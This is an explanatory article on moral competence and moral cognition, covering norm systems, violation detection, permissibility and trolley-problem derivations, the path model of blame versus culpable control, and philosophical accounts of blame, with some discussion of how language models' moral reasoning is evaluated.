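# Moral competence as an aptitude for moral tasks: judging blame and permissibility, recognising right and wrong, and reacting emotionally

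## Moral competence and the part that moral cognition plays in it

Moral competence is the set of capacities that lets an agent deal adequately with moral tasks. These tasks include knowing what a community allows and forbids, noticing when someone breaks a rule, judging the act and the person who did it, choosing one's own conduct, and discussing all of this with others. Moral cognition is the part of moral competence that an agent uses to detect, interpret and evaluate morally relevant behaviour, usually someone else's. Psychologists have studied it in adults, children and patients, philosophers have argued about what it consists of, and computer scientists have recently begun to look for it in machines.

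Much of what follows is organised around an account by the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, who wanted to know what a robot would need before people accepted it as a moral partner. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015) defines a competence as an aptitude, "a dispositional capacity to deal adequately with certain tasks". An agent keeps a disposition even when it isn't using it, just as a swimmer keeps the ability to swim while asleep. The definition mentions only tasks and how well the agent handles them, so it leaves open what the agent is made of. To find out which tasks count as moral, Malle and Scheutz listed the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another in their social relationships. They do not claim to have settled what "true" moral competence is, and a philosopher who thinks that morality requires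 more than people expect will find the list too short.

### Five elements and their order

Malle and Scheutz list five elements of moral competence: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision and action, and moral communication. They tentatively order these so that prerequisites come first.

Moral competence rests on norms, which are standards of conduct that members of a community mostly follow and demand of one another. Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, explain that people treat an instruction as a norm, rather than as a goal or a habit, when they take into account that enough others follow it and that enough others expect it of each other. If most people in an office drink coffee at ten but nobody demands it, drinking coffee at ten is a habit. Voiklis and Malle place moral and conventional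 norms on one continuum. Norms at the moral end belong to a hierarchy with abstract principles and values at the top, while a norm at the conventional end can stand alone and regulate a single behaviour, or solve a coordination problem such as which side of the road to drive on.

Malle and Scheutz concede that research offers little guidance on how the mind stores all these norms, and they rely on reflection and a small number of studies for the three properties they propose. First, norms are specific to contexts. A place, a time of day, a role, a relationship or a shared goal activates a bundle of norms at once, so an employee who moves from discussion to counting votes in the same meeting switches rules without thinking about it. Second, people keep updating their norms. Someone who moves to another country, for example, has to watch carefully what the locals do, expect and punish. Third,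 norms form a flexible hierarchy, in which a concrete rule (don't eat with your fingers) serves a broader principle (be polite to the elderly), which in turn serves a value such as respect. Within each level some norms outrank others, and the ranking shifts a little with the context.

A moral vocabulary lets an agent represent norms, teach and learn them, and reason about them. It contains words for norms and the qualities of agents, for violations and violators, and for responses to violations, both by others (blame, forgive) and by the violator (excuse, justify). The remaining three elements draw on these norms and words. In moral cognition, an agent applies norms to behaviour it observes. In moral decision making, the same norms constrain the agent's own choice of action, which Malle and Scheutz see as the only difference between moral decisions and other decisions. Moral communication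 depends on both, because an agent has to reach a judgement before it can express one, and has to know why it acted before it can explain itself. Someone who broke a norm on purpose is expected to give reasons that might justify the act, while someone who broke it by accident is expected to give a cause that might excuse it. An agent that cannot tell whether it acted intentionally will therefore offer the wrong kind of explanation.

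The other four elements of moral competence depend strictly on norms, but less strictly on one another. Malle and Scheutz expect people to treat a robot as a moral agent that has obligations and can fittingly be blamed once they perceive it to have norms and at least one of the others. So an agent need not acquire every element in order, and we can't infer from its having a higher element that it has all the others.

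### Competence without agency, and competence in part

Much of the older debate about moral machines concerned moral agency, and scholars proposed embodiment, consciousness, a soul or free will as criteria for it. Malle and Scheutz treat moral competence separately, partly because they think these criteria raise more conceptual questions than they answer. They also argue that the usual definitions of a moral agent, as something that can act according to right and wrong or that others could hold responsible, conflate three things: a capacity for decision and action, a mastery of norms, and whatever properties make it proper for others to judge the agent. Separating these lets an investigator study each in turn. For example, Malle and Scheutz report that most ordinary people take free will to mean only a capacity to choose and to act intentionally without much obstruction, which can be tested,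 unlike a metaphysical freedom from causes.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* and add a third term. On their account, moral competence concerns identifying and evaluating the relevant considerations, moral agency concerns acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility for one's actions, and moral status concerns whether others can wrong or harm the entity itself. A newborn baby has moral status but no moral competence yet, which shows that the questions are separate.

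Unlike agency on most accounts, moral competence can be partial. An agent may be able to make moral judgements but not moral decisions, or may do both well but be unable to communicate about them. Each capacity can also come in degrees, as it does in children and some patients. Malle and Scheutz mention young children, who detect many norm violations but have trouble fitting norms into their own plans, and people on the autism spectrum, who recognise violations although their everyday behaviour often conflicts with norms and conventions. Having norms and recognising violations of them is a separate ability from building norms into a plan of action, so an agent can judge well and still act badly.

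Creatures can also behave laudably without being able to praise such behaviour, according to the philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Miklós Kürthy (2019) quotes in *“Ought Implies Can” as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*. Kürthy compares this with language, where speaking and understanding use the same knowledge through different processes, so a theory of one is not yet a theory of the other. Predicting conduct therefore requires evidence beyond tests of judgement.

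### What moral cognition has to do

Voiklis and Malle use "moral cognition" more broadly than it is used here, for the whole set of capacities, and suggest in a footnote that "moral competence" might be a better name. But their model of how people respond to witnessing a wrong fits the narrower sense well. After a negative event, the observer works out whether an agent who violated a norm caused it. If so, the observer infers what the agent knew, wanted and intended, and judges wrongness or blame. The observer then decides whether to criticise the agent in public, and may stay silent out of fear of retaliation or because of a junior position. Moral cognition in the narrower sense covers the middle of this sequence, in which the observer detects a violation, judges the act, judges the agent, and reacts, often with emotion.

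Detection sounds like the easy part. Malle and Scheutz illustrate it with one sentence: "Sarah faked an injury after an automobile accident." Nearly every adult reader sees at once that Sarah has done something wrong, yet the sentence mentions no insurer, no claim and no money. To get from the words to the violation, a reader or a machine has to

- pick out the behaviour that matters (the faking) from the rest of the event;
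- take "after an automobile accident" as the cue to a context, although "after" could mean a minute later or three weeks later;
- combine the faked injury with the accident and arrive at insurance, which neither phrase mentions;
- call up the norms that belong to insurance, among them the prohibition on feigning injuries, and match the behaviour against them.

All the moral content comes from the norm network and from knowledge of how the world works. An actor who fakes an injury on stage violates no norm, but a system that had only learned to flag the word "faked" would correctly flag Sarah and also wrongly flag the actor. Malle and Scheutz therefore consider recognising context the biggest challenge in detecting violations, though not an insurmountable one.

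Some violations can be recognised with less context. In another of their examples, Paul loses his job, walks into the personnel manager's office and shoots her. A verb like "shot" makes a grave violation very likely whatever the context, so the observer mainly has to check whether anything might justify it. Losing a job does not justify the shooting, but it might be justified if the manager had been holding two hostages in her office.

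A system that classified such sentences correctly would detect violations, but it would not determine how much criticism Sarah deserves. To do that, it has to consider the agent. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a t-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three quarters of people judge that she did so intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears, because it is clear that she meant to take it and that the need was her reason. If they learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, the act becomes an accident, even though the shirt still leaves the shop unpaid for. A competent judge starts with a fairly strong presumption of intention, strengthens or weakens it in response to a few words, and then considers what Sharon caused, what she knew, and what she could and should have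 done differently. Judgements of how bad an event is, whether an action is permissible, whether it was wrong and how much blame someone deserves require different amounts of this information, and theories of moral judgement disagree about the details.

People who detect a violation often react emotionally. They feel something bad, sometimes with a racing heart and a scowl. Malle and Scheutz found the literature unclear about what the feeling does. It might mark that something important has happened, prompt the observer to look for a cause, or bias the search towards evidence that allows the observer to blame somebody. In 2015 they saw no compelling evidence that moral judgement requires emotion, and they expected people to care little if a machine lacked it, as long as the machine's judgements were sensitive to the right facts. They made an exception for communication. A listener may well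 take offence at a flat statement that a man deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting a child in the face, because people expect one another to condemn such things with some feeling, and failing to do so can itself break a norm.

The word "adequate" in the definition still needs a standard. Voiklis and Malle point out that laboratory researchers rarely have an objective criterion for the correct moral judgement. Researchers who diagnose a "bias" have usually decided for themselves which facts people ought to ignore. Voiklis and Malle propose using the criteria by which members of a community accept or reject each other's judgements. For instance, people reject intense blame when the norm was trivial or the violation unavoidable, and participants in one set of studies disapproved more of criticism that was too harsh for a mild offence than of criticism that was too gentle. Researchers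 can measure these criteria, but using them makes adequacy relative to the community. Voiklis and Malle acknowledge that members of a group may demand fair blame for one another but not for outsiders they dislike. Someone who judged those outsiders with prejudice would then still meet the group's standard.

### Other meanings of moral competence

Other researchers use the same two words for something else, and they look for different evidence.

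In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge with limited memory and attention. English grammar allows "the cat the dog the man owned chased ran off", but most speakers can't follow it because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. The legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail applied the distinction to morality, and in *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) he set out to describe moral knowledge with concepts and models like those of Chomsky's linguistics. In the version of this programme that Kürthy defends, a moral faculty applies a set of principles to a representation of an action and produces a verdict.

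Moral competence is then the knowledge of those principles, which people need not be able to state. Investigators infer it from patterns in people's judgements, after discounting mistakes that have other causes. Kürthy gives the example of an illiterate man who fails a written test of moral judgement, from which a careless examiner might wrongly conclude that his moral faculty was defective. Emotion is harder to classify, because it belongs to competence if it helps to generate moral judgements but to performance if it only disturbs or colours them. Mahlmann, in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, complains that recent studies in moral psychology are presented as being about competence but sometimes overlook the distinction between competence and performance altogether.

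Some developmental psychologists also include conduct in moral competence. Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral development as a series of stages, defined moral competence as making judgements and decisions based on one's own moral principles and acting in accordance with them. Someone who reasons consistently from principles would show it whichever side of a dispute they took. Georg Lind built a test on this idea. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* describes the test as an attempt to measure a person's morality separately from their opinions and beliefs. The test uses statements about two dilemmas, one faced by a doctor and the other by two workers, so it measures moral reasoning but not whether people act on their principles.

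The most recent definitions come from work on language models, the programs that power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. Researchers have put moral questions to them for several years, but Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that researchers too often look only at whether the verdict was right. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) found that none of nine leading models followed a coherent policy across three simulated jobs.

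In a paper in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance from moral competence. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. Evidence of competence would therefore have to show what a judgement depends on. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, so a competent judge should change the verdict if the party is added to the case, but not if the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday. A correct answer to a single case can't show this, especially when the case and commentary on it may have been in the system's training data.

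According to Freire and colleagues, Haas and colleagues start from Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Chomsky warned against concluding from a mistake that a speaker lacks the knowledge. Haas and colleagues worry about the opposite error with language models, which is to conclude from a fluent answer that the model has the knowledge.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, with moral competence as the part that concerns moral reasons. He divides it into an analytical half (recognising and understanding the reasons) and a practical half (being disposed to act on them). Someone can have one half without the other, as when one person knows the right action but has no inclination to take it, while another reasons poorly but does the right thing by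 instinct. An agent would give evidence of the analytical half by picking out the relevant features of a case, connecting them with reasons, and arguing from there to a sensible conclusion, but only its actions could be evidence of the practical half.

Lazar thinks that current models are close to solving the analytical task for short written cases, while May does not believe that current systems have moral competence. They disagree less than it seems, because Lazar's claim is about reasoning well about a written case, and May wants proof that the relevant considerations produced the answer. A single project can also define moral competence one way and test something else. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but according to Lazar, a co-author, the project collected written analyses of twelve cases.

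### Does competence require caring?

Many people will feel that all these lists leave something out. If someone could name every wrong in a newspaper and assign blame as the fairest readers would, but did not mind any of it, should we call that person morally competent? Freire and colleagues report that accounts of human moral judgement usually treat inference as one capacity among others, such as affective evaluation, bodily experience, social learning and taking part in a community's practices. They conclude that current language models do not have moral competence if the term is reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others as well as evaluation. They add that people, unlike models, live with the consequences of their moral decisions.

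Malle and Scheutz responded to an earlier form of this objection, which claimed that a moral robot would have to feel the pain of others. They argued that feeling it is not enough, because a person can feel another's pain and still act cruelly. People want others to take their pain into account when they act. If an agent did so by attending carefully to others' states instead of sharing them, few people would deny that it acted morally. On this view, an agent shows that it cares through what it is willing to prioritise, attend to and help with. The reply works better for conduct than for responsibility, which it hardly covers, and anyone who thinks that motives make an act moral will reject it.

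For the study of moral cognition, it is enough to make the more modest reply that competence can be partial. A researcher can then ask whether a child, a patient or a machine detects violations, or adjusts blame to intention, without first deciding whether it cares. Critics can accept the results and still deny that it is fully competent. But inferring good conduct from good judgement then requires further evidence, since concern and motivation may be what connects the two in people. Lazar, whose own work has so far dealt mostly with the analytical half, accepts this. He notes that people who want to behave better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct route, and he calls the hope that better moral understanding will lead to better behaviour in machines a bet that might prove wrong.

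## Theories of permissibility, wrongness and blame

Psychologists who study "moral judgement" have variously asked people how bad a behaviour is, whether it is permissible, whether it is morally wrong, and how much blame the agent deserves. In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) collected these and several other wordings, and argued that researchers can't safely assume that a result found with one wording holds for another. He sorts people's judgements about a norm violation into four classes.

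| Class | Typical object | Information used | Social function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (good, bad) | Anything, including accidents and people | Behaviour and outcome | Tracking violations, starting a search for information |
| Norm judgement (permissible, required, forbidden) | An intentional action that nobody has performed yet | The action | Teaching, persuading, affirming norms |
| Wrongness judgement | An intentional action that someone has performed | The action and the agent's mental states | Declaring a violation, reminding others of the norm |
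| Blame judgement | A person's intentional action, or unintentional behaviour and its outcome | Outcome, causality, intentionality, mental states, preventability | In public: criticising the person, regulating future behaviour |

Permissibility judgements belong to the second class. All four classes depend on a comparison with norms, which the judge may make without noticing. Malle bases parts of this scheme on experiments and offers other parts as hypotheses. He found little research on the judgements' social functions.

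People can evaluate anything as bad, including a broken leg or an unfunny joke. Electrical signs of evaluation appear in the brain within 300 to 600 milliseconds, so this early response can use only a little information. Someone who sees a man shove a woman to the ground will immediately think it is bad, but may reconsider on noticing that he pushed her out of the path of a car.

Wrongness applies to fewer things, namely intentional actions that violate a moral norm, such as breaking someone else's leg. When Malle drew 100 random uses of "morally wrong" from a large collection of American English, only one referred to something arguably unintentional. Wrongness also depends on the agent's reasons. A father who hurts his daughter does wrong, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. Norm judgements usually leave out such reasons. For example, someone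 who announces that attendance is required has not considered anyone's reasons for staying away. An action can therefore be forbidden in general but not morally wrong on a particular occasion.

Blame comes in degrees, takes full account of justifications, and applies to accidents as well as deliberate acts. People readily ask how much blame a person deserves for what happened but rarely ask how wrong what happened was, and Malle found no example of the latter phrase in a corpus of a billion words.

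Theorists have drawn the boundaries between these judgements differently. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) put permissibility and wrongness in a single class of judgements about events, and experimenters still disagree about how distinct the two are. Anyone who tests a machine's moral judgement has to choose which of these judgements to test, and a machine that does well on one may do badly on the others.

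### Permissible and forbidden

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, prohibition and permission. It can define all three in terms of one. If F(A) stands for "A is forbidden", then

- A is permissible if and only if A is not forbidden: P(A) ↔ ¬F(A);
- A is obligatory if and only if not doing A is forbidden: O(A) ↔ F(¬A).

Every action is then either permissible or forbidden. An action that no rule mentions is not forbidden, so it is permissible. If the rules never require and forbid the same action, every obligatory action is also permissible.

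If people used the words in this way, a researcher could ask either question and work out the answer to the other. But Malle points to a well-known wording effect in surveys, in which more people typically decline to allow something than agree to forbid it. One plausible reason is that forbidding is something an authority does, while failing to allow can be just an absence of permission. Nobody has ruled on some actions, so logicians distinguish weak permission (no rule forbids the action) from strong permission (a rule grants it). An action that is not forbidden is weakly permitted by definition, but a person who asks "Is this allowed?" often wants to know about strong permission.

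People also use "permissible" differently in conversation than in deontic logic. Parents are obliged to feed their children, so in deontic logic it is permissible for them to do so, but telling a parent that it is permissible would seem to suggest that it is optional.

In one respect, usage does agree with deontic logic, because people mostly treat permissibility as a matter of yes or no. In the same corpus, "bad" occurs 216 times more often in phrases that express a degree ("pretty bad", "worse") than in categorical ones, whereas for "permissible" and similar words the ratio is between 0.2 and 1.5. Many experiments nonetheless ask people to rate permissibility on a scale. Malle notes that researchers have rarely examined how people interpret the different deontic words. A machine programmed with deontic logic would be consistent but would sometimes misinterpret what a person means by "not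 allowed".

### Means, side effects and the trolley

Deontic logic relates verdicts to one another but does not determine which actions are forbidden. John Mikhail, who compares moral knowledge with grammar, has a theory of how people reach these verdicts.

He developed it using two cases known as trolley problems. In the switch case, a runaway train is about to kill five men, and a bystander can throw a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by throwing a man off a bridge into the train's path. Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, recalls an early study of 40 people in which most judged throwing the switch permissible and throwing the man impermissible. Many were puzzled by their own answers. One participant, who noted that the end result was the same, wrote, "I don't know why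 I chose differently in the second scenario".

In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail describes people as intuitive lawyers with tacit knowledge of two legal rules, which they use but cannot state. One is the prohibition of intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact with another person's body. Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, analyses battery using American legal definitions. The basic case is a voluntary act, intended to bring about harmful or offensive contact, that results in harmful contact. The accused can then offer a defence, such as self-defence or the other person's consent. Mikhail suggests that some animals may share the basic case with us, while the defences may be uniquely human.

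The other rule, the principle of double effect, permits an action that causes an otherwise prohibited harm if the agent does not intend the harm as either an end or a means, the good effects outweigh it, and no better alternative is available.

To apply these rules, the mind has to turn a story into a plan with an end, means and side effects. Mikhail draws the plan as a tree and gives each event a time. The derivation for the switch case is as follows.

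1. The bystander throws the switch.
2. The train turns. At that moment the five men are out of danger, so the bystander has reached the end.
3. Later, the train hits the man on the side track. This is harmful contact without consent, which makes it a battery, and his death makes it a homicide.
4. Both harms come after the end and contribute nothing to it. If the side track had been empty, the plan would have worked equally well. The harms are therefore side effects.
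5. The bystander foresees the harm but does not intend it, five lives outweigh one, and there is no better alternative. The action is permissible.

The footbridge case has the same number of deaths but a different order.

1. The bystander takes hold of the man and throws him. Both are contacts to which he has not consented.
2. The train hits him, which is a further battery.
3. The collision stops the train, and only now are the five men safe.
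4. All three batteries come before the end and lead to it. Without the man, the plan would fail. The batteries are therefore means.
5. The bystander intends the harm, so the principle of double effect cannot excuse it, however many lives it saves. The action is impermissible.

Mikhail classes the death as a side effect in both cases. The man's body stops the train whether or not he survives, so the bystander doesn't need him to die. A rule against intended killing would therefore treat the two cases alike, and the theory can distinguish them only because it also prohibits the intended contact.

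The theory also applies to cases it was not built on. Suppose the bystander pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor under the man on the bridge. Nobody grabs or throws him, but the plan still requires the train to hit him, so the theory still implies that the action is impermissible. If people judged the trapdoor much more leniently than the push, the two rules would not fully explain their judgements. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment in which personal force affected permissibility judgements, but only when the agent harmed someone intentionally. The distinction between means and side effects therefore seems to matter, but probably together with something else.

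The derivation reproduces people's verdicts, which is some evidence that people represent actions in this way. It is weaker evidence for Mikhail's view that the rules are innate, because a child could in principle learn them. Others explain the same verdicts by a conflict between emotion and deliberate calculation. Mikhail replies that we have to recognise an act as battery before we can be upset by it.

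Researchers also disagree about what permissibility judgements take into account. Malle lists only the action as their main information, and Voiklis and Malle write that the agent's particular mental states matter less for permissibility than for wrongness. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that judgements of permissibility and wrongness both depend mainly on the agent's mental states, and that blame also depends on whether the agent caused harm. Mikhail's trees suggest a way to reconcile the two views. Before anyone has acted, the description of the action already contains a plan, which people can assess without knowing anything about who might carry it out. Once a particular person has acted, people asked about permissibility may consider what that person had in mind.

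An artificial judge of permissibility would need to build such a plan from a story that never uses the words "means" or "side effect". It could, for example, work out what would happen if the man were not there. It would also need to classify a train hitting a man as harmful contact, and take into account which defences the community accepts. A machine that only counted deaths would allow the push. One that had learned to reject actions described with the word "throw" might reject throwing the switch, and would allow the use of the trapdoor.

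### The path model of blame

People can often call an act wrong without being asked for a reason, but it would be much stranger to announce that someone deserves blame and be unable to say why. Malle and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that blame is a public act as well as a private judgement. Publicly blaming someone can harm them, so the community expects the blamer to have grounds. Kupfer et al. (2026) argue in *Mental states* that people are less strict about evidence of mental states when they praise than when they blame, because praise benefits its target and carries little risk, while blame can provoke retaliation.

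In the path model, people reach a judgment of blame by working through the grounds for it in order. An observer first detects an event that violates a norm, and then asks whether an agent caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be sad or angry but has no one to blame. The agent must also be able to understand norms and control their behaviour accordingly, which is why we don't blame infants. If there is such an agent, the observer asks whether they caused the event intentionally, and the next step depends on the answer.

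When an act is intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Self-defence or a greater good can justify the act and leave little or no blame, while a selfish or vengeful reason increases blame. When an event is unintentional, the agent had no reason for causing it, so the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented it and whether they could have. The obligation to prevent it often comes from a role, such as driver or dentist. The capacity to prevent it is both mental (being able to foresee the event) and physical (being able to stop it). People blame the agent only if they believe or assume that the agent had both the obligation and the capacity. Malle and colleagues consider this an advance on Cushman's model, which predicts only that blame will be low when intention is absent and does not explain why we blame some accidents severely and others not at all.

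The case of Sharon, who left a shop with a t-shirt she had not paid for, shows how the steps work together. The event violates a property norm, and Sharon caused it. Most people presume she acted intentionally, so an observer who stopped at this point would probably blame her for stealing, with some doubt about whether it was an accident.

Now the observer learns that Sharon was homeless and needed a shirt. This raises blame by removing the doubt about her intention, but it also lowers blame by supplying a reason that might justify the theft. How much the reason lowers blame depends on what the community accepts as a justification. Most people would be more lenient if the night was freezing than if a shelter next door was giving away clothes. If she had taken the shirt to sell it for drugs, learning this would also remove the doubt about her intention, but the reason would increase blame.

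Suppose instead that Sharon forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room. The act is now unintentional, so the observer asks whether she should and could have prevented it. Customers have an obligation not to walk out in the shop's clothes, and Sharon could easily have looked at what she was wearing. She therefore deserves some blame for carelessness, but much less than a thief. If a fire alarm had sent everyone running into the street, she would have had little chance to notice and would deserve hardly any blame. If she noticed the shirt at the bus stop and decided to keep it, the observer would have a new, intentional act to judge and would ask about her reasons again.

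The same fact can therefore matter on one path and not on the other. Sharon's poverty may justify a deliberate theft, but it neither justifies nor excuses forgetting. It might, however, make a suspicious observer doubt that she forgot. A judge that only added up good and bad facts about her would reduce her blame because of her poverty in both cases.

People follow the steps in this order by default, but they can skip a step when the event already makes the answer clear. Nobody who hears of a school shooting wonders whether it was intentional. In an example from Malle and colleagues, someone forgot his wife's birthday. We infer from "forgot" that it was unintentional, and from "wife" that he had an obligation to remember. The steps can also run automatically or consciously, so a fast judgement of blame is not in itself evidence against the model. Malle found that people need only about 1,600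 milliseconds to judge blame, roughly as long as they need to consciously rate how bad something is.

The model does predict the order in which people look for missing information, and Guglielmo and Malle tested this in two experiments. In one, participants read about a norm violation and could ask any question. They mostly asked about causes when they knew only the event, about intention when they knew that an agent had caused it, and about reasons when they knew that the act was intentional. When the event was unintentional, they often asked about prevention, but also about the background and other people who might have been involved. In the other experiment, participants accepted or declined offers of information. They were fastest and most likely to accept the kind that the model predicts, even with only two seconds to decide.

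Monroe and Malle tested whether people judge blame along separate paths for accidental and intentional acts. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident, and gave a first judgement of blame. They then learned either whether he could have prevented it, which belongs to the path for accidents, or his reason for doing it, which required a switch to the path for intentional acts. They took longer to revise their judgement when they had to switch, even when most cases required switching, so surprise alone doesn't explain the delay.

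The laboratory that proposed the model also ran these experiments. Participants in the search experiments were instructed to find out who or what was to blame, which encourages an orderly investigation. People might be less thorough when judging someone they dislike.

An artificial judge that followed the path model would need many more abilities than one that only classified actions as permissible or forbidden. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a simple version could scan the parts of a sentence for causes, intentions and reasons. The judge would also have to imagine what Sharon could have done differently, know what customers owe to shops, and state the grounds for its verdict. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* presents a later version of the model, in which those grounds are central because communities set the standards of evidence that blame must meet.

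### Culpable control

Some theories describe blame as the end of an orderly series of stages, but the psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that people often begin nearer the end. In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (2000), he objects that these theories prescribe how a rational observer should assign blame but do not explain how ordinary observers depart from this. He considers these departures a normal part of blaming.

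His culpable control model starts from three elements of any harmful event, namely the agent's mind, the agent's behaviour and the consequences. Observers assess how much control the agent had by looking at the links between them:

- between mind and behaviour, whether the agent acted freely and on purpose;
- between behaviour and consequences, how much the agent contributed to the harm;
- between mind and consequences, whether the agent wanted and foresaw what happened.

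These largely correspond to causality, intentionality and preventability in the path model, and Alicke agrees that people consciously assess them. But he thinks people also react to the event and everyone in it with a quick feeling of approval or dislike. The feeling may come from the evidence, or from the agent's looks, reputation or social group. A negative feeling can increase blame directly. It can also put the observer into what Alicke calls a blame-validation mode, in which the observer exaggerates how much control the agent had, accepts weaker evidence than usual, or looks for facts that support blame. Observers then blame by default and make too little allowance for mitigating circumstances.

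A shop assistant who disliked Sharon on sight might go wrong at each link. He might find it hard to believe that she forgot, insist that anyone would have noticed the shirt, and remember that she had looked nervous. These considerations are all relevant, and he would probably believe that they had led him to his conclusion. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, call theories of this kind "blame-early" because they place blame before the inferences about the agent's mind that are supposed to support it.

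The best-known evidence comes from Alicke, who found that people considered a speeding driver more causally responsible for an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying home to hide a present for his parents. The motive has nothing to do with how the cars collided, so Alicke regards its influence as a bias. Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have imagined the drug owner driving faster or paying less attention. If so, they were drawing a reasonable conclusion about how preventable the accident was. The experimenters did not measure whether participants drew this conclusion.

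The same difficulty arises in a study by Alicke and Davis, in which a homeowner shoots a man he takes to be an intruder. Participants blamed the homeowner more if the dead man turned out to be his daughter's boyfriend than if he was a burglar with a criminal record. Their belief that the homeowner had been negligent accounted statistically for almost all of the difference. Alicke would say that participants reached for negligence to justify a reaction they already had. Malle and colleagues would say that participants noticed that the homeowner's belief was false and inferred that he should have checked. They also observe that participants who read about the boyfriend did not blame the homeowner significantly more than those who learned nothing about the victim, while those who read about the burglar blamed him less, which is the opposite of the pattern that a desire to blame should have produced.

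To decide between the two accounts, an experimenter needs a case in which the reason for disliking someone is not also evidence of what she intended. If participants learn that Sharon has shoplifted before, the path model allows that blame may rise, because an accident now seems less likely. If reliable security footage then shows that she did forget, her record should no longer suggest that she meant to steal, and blame should fall to about the level for any other forgetful customer. In Alicke's model, dislike should continue to raise blame. Even this design would not fully separate the accounts, since participants might think that someone with her record has a stronger obligation to be careful.

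Malle and colleagues propose looking at which inferences change. A general desire to blame should distort judgements of causality, intention and prevention alike, while an inference from evidence should affect only the judgements the evidence is relevant to. In two studies by Nadler, one with McDonnell, information about character changed people's beliefs about the agent's mind but not about causes, which favours the path model. Malle adds that the most direct test would measure the initial evaluation separately from blame and then follow each inference over time, to see which comes first and how accurate it is.

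If people want to blame, they should readily raise their judgement of blame when they hear something bad about the agent and be reluctant to lower it when they hear something good. Monroe and Malle tested this prediction in four studies and found that people revised their blame equally in both directions, ending at the same average level as participants who had received all the information at once. This is hard to reconcile with Alicke's claim that people adjust too little for mitigating facts. But the participants were judging strangers in short vignettes, so people may still adjust too little when they are personally involved.

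*Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014) suggests that victim blaming may be an exception to standard models of blame. Malle and colleagues can partly explain it, since people blame a victim more when they concentrate on what she could have done to prevent the attack. This explains how the judgement proceeds once an observer considers the victim's conduct, but not why anyone would consider it when someone else had committed a crime against her. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, another reply to the path model, by Spellman and a co-author, treats the process as running in both directions. An observer may go back and forth between a sense of who is to blame and thoughts of what might have happened otherwise, and each may change the other. If so, the two may have no fixed order.

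Both sides accept that bias is possible and that evidence matters. Malle concedes that people have a lot of freedom in imagining what someone else could have done or known, and that their motives can influence what they imagine.

Culpable control is useful to the builders of an artificial judge mainly as a warning about bias. The judge would have to reproduce people's biases to predict how they will blame. Judging fairly would require it to avoid those biases, which could be difficult if it had learned from human verdicts. Its stated reasons would not necessarily reveal the problem, because biased people also cite intention and negligence. A better test would be to keep the evidence about Sharon fixed, make her more or less likeable, and check whether the verdict changes.

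### Is blame a judgement at all?

Psychologists usually measure blame by asking how much of it someone deserves, and treat the answer as a judgement. Many philosophers think judging that someone deserves blame is not the same as blaming them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes blame as a response to something bad about a person or their behaviour, and lists beliefs, desires, expectations, emotions and sanctions among the forms the response can take. Philosophers disagree about which of these are essential.

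In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson described what he called reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. They include resentment when someone treats us badly, indignation when they treat someone else badly, and guilt about our own conduct. Resentment fades when we learn that Sharon forgot about the shirt, because forgetting shows no contempt for the shopkeeper. With a small child or someone acting under a delusion, we usually suspend these attitudes altogether and think instead about how to protect, treat or manage the person. On a Strawsonian view, to blame someone is to hold such an attitude towards them, so a person who concluded that Sharon had acted badly but felt no resentment or indignation would not be blaming her.

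T. M. Scanlon based his account of blame on relationships between people. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008) he distinguished between judging that someone is blameworthy and blaming them. To judge someone blameworthy is to judge that their action reveals an attitude towards others that impairs the relations others can have with them. To blame them is to change one's own attitudes and intentions in the way that this impairment makes appropriate. If a friend passes on a secret I told him, for example, I might stop confiding in him and no longer be pleased at his successes, whether or not I am angry.

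Malle and colleagues deny that blame is the same as anger. Patient people blame without anger, participants in experiments assign blame to fictional characters, and we can be angry at the weather without blaming it. A follower of Strawson could answer that the participants only judged the characters blameworthy, without blaming them. Scanlon's account can easily explain how patient people blame, but it less easily explains how we blame the dead and distant strangers, since we have no friendship with them to withdraw. Scanlon replied that all rational beings stand in a basic moral relationship, which includes being ready to help and to trust. Critics think this relationship is too thin to explain the force of blaming a tyrant who died centuries ago.

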